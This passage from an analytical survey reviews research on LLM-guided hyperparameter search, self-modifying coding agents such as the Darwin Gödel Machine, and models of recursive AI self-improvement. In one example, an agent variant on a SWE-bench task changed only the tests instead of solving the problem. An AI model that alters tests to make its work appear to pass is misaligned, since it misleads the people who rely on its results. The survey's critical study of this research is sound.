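The hybrid did about as well with a tiny language model of 0.8 billion parameters as with the 27B model, reaching a loss of 0.9766. When the tiny model controlled 10% of trials, the loss was 0.9744, close to the result with Opus. However, that figure comes from two seeds and is the best of several ratios tried. When the 27B model controlled 80% of trials, the loss rose to 0.9902, worse than with CMA-ES alone.

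The time budget excluded the time the language models took to answer, which favours them. But the Qwen models ran without their step-by-step reasoning mode, and none of the models could look up papers or use code analysis tools. The experiment covered only one task.

### How much is due to the default settings?

A language model may appear to find good settings quickly because someone gave it a good starting point. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight tabular classification problems, with five seeds each. The language model, Claude Haiku, could choose among four types of classifier and adjust their settings.

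The search with Haiku started at 88.7% accuracy, compared with an average of 83.7% for random search's first trial, because the program tested a fixed default configuration before it queried the language model. Over the next 11 evaluations, Haiku's proposals added 0.40 points on the data used to compare settings and nothing measurable on held-out data.

The researchers then gave random search the same default. Haiku led by 0.20 points after two evaluations, had lost its lead after five and was 0.37 points behind after 12. Random search, TPE and another model-based optimiser, all without the default, beat Haiku's 12-evaluation result within 40 evaluations. TPE and the other optimiser draw their first 10 trials at random, so very short searches are a poor test of how well they learn.

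On seven of the eight problems, all the main methods, including the plain default, ended within about two points of each other, which left little for any optimiser to gain. The exception was recognising vehicle types, where random search reached 82.4% on held-out data, while Haiku stayed at 73.3%, about the same as the default. Among seven language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max reached 82.0%, but GPT-5-chat reached only 75.1%. Better models can sometimes escape a poor starting point, but the evidence for this comes from a single problem.

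In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) argues that agents do more than adjust settings. Two language models ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. After several software faults were fixed, the choice of network architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, or 50% when each architecture had the same number of experiments.

This shows that architecture mattered for the task, but not that the agents were good at choosing it. When Li tested 31 random configurations on a second dataset, architecture accounted for 75% of the variation too.

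Li's comparison with random search is more relevant. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965, where 1 is perfect. But Li counted the agents' experiments only from the point when the last fault had been fixed. By then, the agents had already run about 7,500 others and settled on the best source of video features. Random search started without that record, though it found the same features because they were one of only six options. The best configuration in Li's main results scored 0.9245, well below both scores in this comparison, and Li was testing his own system, so the evidence is weak.

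The stronger argument for using language models is that they can make some improvements that are not on any preset list of settings. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that edits the code and data used to further train a 30-billion-parameter model. One of its edits changed the program that mixes the training data, which a search over a fixed grid of hyperparameters could not have done.

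### Tests with newer models

Two later benchmarks used models released after Opus 4.6. In *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), each search also began with Karpathy's training script, but the goal was to reduce one of nine quantities, such as model size, training time or memory. A variant counted only if its loss stayed below 1.05 bits per byte and the other quantities stayed within set limits. Each search had 100 experiments, with up to ten minutes of training each.

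With Claude Opus 5 as the language model, TPE came last among seven methods. It still made large improvements, but much smaller ones than Sequential Search, a simple method in which Opus 5 edits one program and keeps each valid improvement:

| Cost to reduce | Starting program | TPE | Sequential Search with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50.3 million | 26.4 million | 15.2 million |
| Training time to reach the required loss | 600 seconds | 510 seconds | 210 seconds |
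| Peak training memory | 44.0 GiB | 5.9 GiB | 0.57 GiB |
| Decoding time | 465 ms | 231 ms | 99 ms |

These results do not overturn those of Ferreira and colleagues, because the goals were different and TPE could again change only preset hyperparameters. For example, agents made the model smaller by reusing the same block of weights several times in a row, and TPE had no setting for that. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of the language model's knowledge from the benefit of its freedom to change any code. Each variant also had only one training seed.

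Sequential Search is essentially the basic generate-measure-select loop with a language model in place of the random number generator. It ranked second with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several more complex systems. Gideoni and colleagues similarly found that elaborate selection often adds little when a good language model proposes the changes.

Some of the discoveries also worked in longer training. Chen and colleagues used them in a new search, which combined and adapted them to improve the model's quality. After an hour of training, the resulting model had a loss of 0.9112 on held-out text, compared with 0.9295 for a reference model of about the same size.

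*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. Agents using GPT-5.6, Claude 5 and Kimi K3 models had four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. They could test their ideas on a substitute metric that took little compute, but the final score came from a fresh run of up to 12 hours and a test they could not access.

Agents made 290 attempts to improve an algorithm, and 124 scored below the original. Of the 263 attempts that changed anything, 141 kept the learning procedure and adjusted things like running time and hyperparameters. These averaged 0.126 on a scale where 0.1 matches the original and 1 is the best possible score, while attempts that changed the learning procedure averaged 0.226. The agents chose what to change, so part of that difference may be because more capable agents changed the learning procedure more often. With more reasoning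 effort, the share of attempts that changed the learning procedure rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

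## Systems that rewrite their own code

The Gödel machine is at the opposite extreme from random variation, because it changes its own code only after proving that the change will be an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described the design, which is named after the logician Kurt Gödel and remains theoretical. Several later working systems share its name or goal, but they don't try to prove anything about their changes.

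### Proof before every change

A Gödel machine starts with a program in two parts. One part acts in the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the computer's instructions, the machine's own initial program, the rewards and costs of its actions, and whatever its designers know about the environment. The goal is to maximise utility, usually the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

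The search has four steps:

1. Run a short program that writes a candidate rewrite and a proof about it.
2. Accept a line of the proof only if it is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so that no false step can get in.
3. Check whether the last line states that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program alone.
4. If it does, make the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Otherwise, try the next short program.

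If the machine leaves its program alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. A rewrite that made the machine slightly faster but deleted the proof searcher would fail the check if the searcher could be expected to find something better later. Schmidhuber argues that the machine therefore can't get stuck on a local optimum, unlike the random loop.

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Even with unlimited time, the machine will therefore miss some helpful rewrites. A more practical limit is the time and memory a real machine has to find each proof. The time needed to list all possible proofs in order of length grows exponentially with that length. With ten choices per line, there would be 10^50 possible proofs of 50 lines. Schmidhuber's searcher can find a long proof much sooner if a short program can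 generate it, but a useful rewrite may not have a proof that a short program can generate.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most changes to a real AI system can't, in practice, be proved beneficial. Its example is adding tools to a coding agent, where a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof that the tool helps would have to cover how a language model with billions of weights reacts to it on every kind of task the agent might meet, and the proof would be worthless if its axioms described those tasks wrongly. Testing the agent with the tool on 60 tasks takes only hours, though the result is noisy.

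### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with such a test. It changes only the agent's harness, and the language model's weights stay fixed. A language model writes every change on purpose, so the system is not an example of random variation. It resembles the generate-measure-select loop because measured scores determine which agents are likely to have descendants. One cycle works as follows:

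1. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. Have a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. The model proposes one general improvement and describes it as a software issue.
3. Let the parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, make the change in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of the 60 tasks and ranks among the top two gets another 140.
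5. Store the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

If an agent solves a fraction a of its tasks and has c working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the search is about ten times as likely to pick the better agent. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as the weaker agent's if that agent still has none.

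The agent doesn't diagnose its own failures, although Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to that, and it can't change how the search picks parents or manages the archive. The model that diagnoses the failures also receives the hidden tests for the failed task, so answers could leak into the harness. The researchers inspected the logs and changes and found no sign of this.

The first agent had deliberately simple tools. It could run shell commands and view or overwrite only whole files. After 80 cycles, the best agent could view selected lines and replace a specific piece of text. It also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them.

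Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate search used 50 Polyglot tasks, and the score on those tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full set of 225 tasks, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. We would expect a smaller gain on the full set because of the winner's curse.

### Greedy selection against an archive

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the search with one part changed. These are the scores in per cent:

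| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the newest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The last version has neither the archive nor selection by score, since a working child replaces its parent even if it is worse. Its score of 23.0% may not be a real improvement, because if 41 unchanged copies of the starting agent each attempted 60 tasks, the best could score up to 11 points above 20% by luck. A language model's changes therefore seem to have achieved little here unless the search also chose which ones to build on.

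Greedy selection, as in the basic loop, always builds on the best agent. It did much better than no selection, but the full system gained another 10 points by sometimes building on weaker agents. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, from cycles 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a greedy search would have abandoned them.

The evidence that the archive helps is still limited. At a score of 50%, the standard error on 200 tasks is 3.5 points, so the gap of about 10 points on SWE-bench is probably not just noise in the tests. But the paper describes only one SWE-bench run of the full system, and another run could have turned out differently. On 50 Polyglot tasks, the standard error is nearly 7 points. Three Polyglot runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the full system's result is fairly repeatable.

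The full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the version with a fixed improver and the version that built on the newest agent. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. About half of the 80 children in the full run could still edit code, so testing those children alone cost roughly $14,000. Only a third could in the two cheaper versions, which probably explains much of the difference in cost.

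The harness found on SWE-bench also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting harness, and with o3-mini it scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. The harness found on Polyglot transferred less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, a gain of about three of 225 tasks each time. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains this small could be noise.

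SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as OpenAI said after auditing it in February 2026. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the benchmark's problems were also in frontier models' training data. Memorisation distorts comparisons between two harnesses less when both run the same model, because both can draw on the same memorised material. A harness may still gain points by making the model better at recalling a known solution.

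### The missing control with random edits

None of the papers on the Darwin Gödel Machine and the three later systems described below reports a control that replaces the language model's changes with random edits. The version that always builds on the newest agent removes selection but keeps the model's changes. A random-edit control with selection intact would show how much of the gain selection could produce without the model's informed changes.

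Random edits did improve a working neural network in AutoML-Zero, the closest comparison to a random search over the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, but AutoML-Zero's programs were much simpler and could be tested far faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine's harness is ordinary Python, which random edits easily break. With only 80 children, a random search would probably end close to where it started, and any rise in its top score would mostly be luck.

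Testing 80 randomly edited agents for the control would cost at most about $400, since each 60-task Polyglot test with o3-mini cost about $5. The result would also show how far the top score rises when few or none of the changes help, a useful baseline for the other versions.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent with a higher test score is a better parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is only weakly true. They compared each agent's score with the best score any of its descendants later reached. In runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation, weighted towards agents with more tests, was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

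The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its two children pass 3 each, so the family passes 12 of 30, or 40%. Agent B passes 4 of 10 and its two children pass 7 each, so its family passes 18 of 30, or 60%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as a parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

To choose a parent, the system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the success rate of that agent's family, then picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide for a family with few tests, so an agent from an untested family can still be chosen. As the budget runs out, the distributions narrow and the choice depends more on the measured rates.

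The system also tests agents on one task at a time, and after each test it decides whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents. If every agent were tested on all 60 tasks, 800 tests would cover only 13.

The pooled rate predicted the best descendant better than a single agent's score did, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues excluded the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant from the calculation to avoid counting the same results twice. The advantage is less clear when every agent counts equally, with SWE-bench correlations of 0.51 for the pooled rate and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's score.

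With 800 task runs each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the SWE-bench score from 40.0% to 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine raised it to 53.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 60. The difference in computing time is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. Part of that reduction comes from writing and testing agents at the same time, rather than from choosing better parents.

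A larger search used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 task runs with GPT-5 mini, and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent scored 40.1% on tasks from a related set, SWE-bench Lite, that were not part of the search, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a harness designed by people. The researchers also tested the agent on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live Lite, because of concerns that models had trained on SWE-bench tasks. It scored 27.0% with GPT-5.1 Codex mini, ahead of the leaderboard's previous best of 24.7%, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

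Wang and colleagues also prove that, given the exact quality of an agent's best descendant, a search could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine. This holds in a simplified setting where proofs use no resources, tests are repeatable and only the final agent matters. The pooled test rate only estimates the best descendant's quality, so the proof doesn't show how closely the real system matches a Gödel machine.

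### Learning from records of earlier changes

SIFT and ELITE reduce the cost of testing by having a language model read the variants' code. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) also uses no benchmark tasks during the search, but its agent learns from records of how earlier agents changed themselves. The records contain each earlier agent's reasoning, commands, command results and final edits.

The search follows two lines of descent for ten generations. Agents in one line are instructed to add abilities they lack, and agents in the other to get better at changing their approach when something fails. In each generation, both agents read the two records from the previous generation, edit a copy of their own code, and pass it on, and no score is used to select which edits survive.

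Agents can find faults in the records that also matter for ordinary coding. In one search, a tool shortened long lines of text by cutting out the middle, which sometimes hid the text the agent was looking for. An agent in the other lineage found this fault in the record and made the tool centre each excerpt on the match. Agents in the first lineage then reproduced the fault and adopted the repair. Other edits mainly helped with self-modification. For example, agents running on GPT models built a reader for the records but never used it on benchmark tasks.

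The search with DeepSeek models cost $4.03. Both final agents solved 86.7% of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 81.7%. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, they solved 73.0% and 71.9%, up from 65.2%. With more reasoning and higher limits, one of them reached 82.0% on Terminal-Bench, tying with Codex, the best of nine harnesses in a public comparison that used the same model. In the search with GPT models, one agent rose from 43.8% to 55.1% on Terminal-Bench, but the other reached only 44.9%.

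Most of the drop in cost from $22,000 to $4 comes from cheaper language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine cost almost $6 per SWE-bench task, while SelfSearch's starting agent cost about two cents per task with DeepSeek. At that price, testing 80 agents on 60 tasks would cost about $100. SelfSearch saves the rest by making only about 20 changes and not testing them. The $4.03 excludes the later tests that showed the final agents were good.

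Yang and colleagues also ran two searches guided by test scores, which cost $7.90 and $8.59 with DeepSeek. The agent from the cheaper search, which kept an archive, solved 86.4% of the 110 SWE-bench tasks that neither search had used. Both SelfSearch agents solved 87.3%, or one more task. Each score-guided search chose its winner on only ten tasks, too few to separate good agents reliably, so the result shows that SelfSearch can match a cheap test-based search but doesn't show that it can match a thorough one.

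### Comparing failures across variants

Most of these systems base the diagnosis on the record of the parent or of a few chosen parents. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead use the records of every variant that has attempted the same task, a method they call population-centred evolution.

A program first counts how the variants' attempts ended. A language model then compares successes with failures, checks which earlier edits were meant to solve the problem, and suggests files to inspect. A further step checks the model's explanation against the parent's code before proposing a change.

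In one example, 17 variants had attempted the same SWE-bench task. Six had solved it, ten had submitted empty answers and one had changed only the tests. Earlier edits had allowed more retries, but these hadn't stopped the empty answers. The comparison showed that the code that ended each attempt never checked whether the agent had produced a solution. The new version added this check and allowed a limited number of repair attempts.

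The main comparison was with Group-Evolving Agents, a method in which a few parents share their records. Both methods used the same models and starting harness and made two children in each of ten generations:

| Result | Starting agent | Group-Evolving Agents | Population-centred evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | 52.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Polyglot, 225 tasks | 65.1% | 90.8% | 96.7% |
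| Tokens for the SWE-bench search | | 2.98 billion | 1.92 billion |
| Tokens for the Polyglot search | | 0.99 billion | 0.41 billion |

The scores in the table come from one search per method and benchmark. Yan and colleagues ran two searches with each method on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot, and every population-centred search reached a higher top score than any search with the other method. The token counts include the extra analysis. The new method saved tokens by making shorter attempts at the tasks, although it made slightly more of them.

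Comparing variants seems to matter more than the amount of information. In another Polyglot search, the diagnosis was based on a separate summary of each variant, with no overall comparison. That search ended with a top score between 90% and 93%, as did the searches that used only the parents' records. All the searches that included a comparison ended between 98% and 100%.

The researchers' explanation for this is less well supported. They observe that a population of variants together solves many more tasks than its best member, and conclude that useful abilities are spread across the population. But repeated attempts also solve more tasks by chance. If 20 identical agents each had a 30% chance of solving a task, at least one would almost certainly succeed. In one of their checks, the best agent from Group-Evolving Agents attempted each of 60 Polyglot tasks five times. It averaged 92% but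 solved every task at least once. Some of the gap between the population and its best member is therefore due to chance, which no change to the harness can transfer from one agent to another.

### A better harness or a better improver

A rising benchmark score shows that the harness has improved. Gains compound only if the improved agent is also better at making the next improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers expect this to follow, because editing a harness is itself a coding task. One way to test the claim is to let the harness accumulate changes while the original agent continues to write all of them. Two of the systems have such a control. The scores are in per cent, and for SelfSearch they are averages of the two final agents:

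| System and test | Start | Original agent makes all changes | Updated agent makes changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 50 Polyglot tasks | 14.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |
| SelfSearch with GPT, 120 SWE-bench tasks | 75.0 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| SelfSearch with DeepSeek, 120 SWE-bench tasks | 81.7 | 83.8 | 86.7 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 19 points on SWE-bench without updating the improver, and updating it added another 11. Updating the improver also raised the share of children that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%, which is more direct evidence that the improver got better. For SelfSearch, the differences of 1.7 and 2.9 points amount to two to four tasks out of 120 and could easily be noise.

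Even the 11 points may reflect a single upgrade to the editing tool. The original agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line. An agent with a better tool breaks fewer files, but it gains this advantage only once. Researchers could test whether the improver keeps getting better by taking agents from several points in a search, giving each the same harness to improve and the same number of attempts, and comparing the results. If agents from cycle 80 improved the harness no more than agents from cycle 20, the compounding would have stopped.

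The Huxley-Gödel Machine's correlations don't show whether an agent has successful descendants because it is good at rewriting code or just because they inherit its good harness.

The searches also start from agents with large weaknesses that are easy to fix. Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and SelfSearch found ways to view part of a file and replace a specific piece of text, which people designing coding agents had already shown to be useful. ELITE got most of its gain from its first accepted update. When Yan and colleagues extended a Polyglot search to 20 generations, it reached a perfect score on its 60 tasks in generation 2, so those tasks could not show whether later agents were better.

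Fixed weights limit all of these systems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training code and train a new model. They did not try this because of the computation it would take, since each test would include a whole training run.

### How strong the feedback is in AI research

The same question applies to AI research as a whole, where language models already help build their successors. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, their term for progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power.

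Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when reaching a given level of ability takes half as much training computation. In the basic model, progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of A on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of AI capabilities on that rate, and c is the effect of A on capabilities. The direct effect can be small because the easy discoveries come first. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total effect, a + bc, is then 0.8, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by only 0.8%. The feedback speeds up research, but the percentage growth rate still falls over time. If b rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

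To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents launched. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4, and 15% to a factor of 4.

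The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues call the uncertainty in both the data and the model vast. They also find ample evidence that the effect is growing. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but could be soon.

The model also suggests why a search that improves only the harness may stall. If a process has two necessary parts that at first use equal shares of its total computing, and AI improves only one, then even cutting that part's computing to zero would only double the overall efficiency. Further progress then depends on the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt, and they expect AI to help most with parts that researchers can check using few resources.

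Experiments could be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. If better AI systems propose more ideas but each idea still needs a large test, computing power will limit how quickly research can speed up.

The speed of progress is not a reliable sign of how strong the feedback is. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers who start out more productive make faster progress, but this doesn't change whether the feedback amplifies itself. The feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and can stop being so as research gets harder. When organisations share their improvements, the feedback can become self-amplifying across the field even if it wouldn't within any one of them alone, so measurements from a single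 laboratory could miss it.
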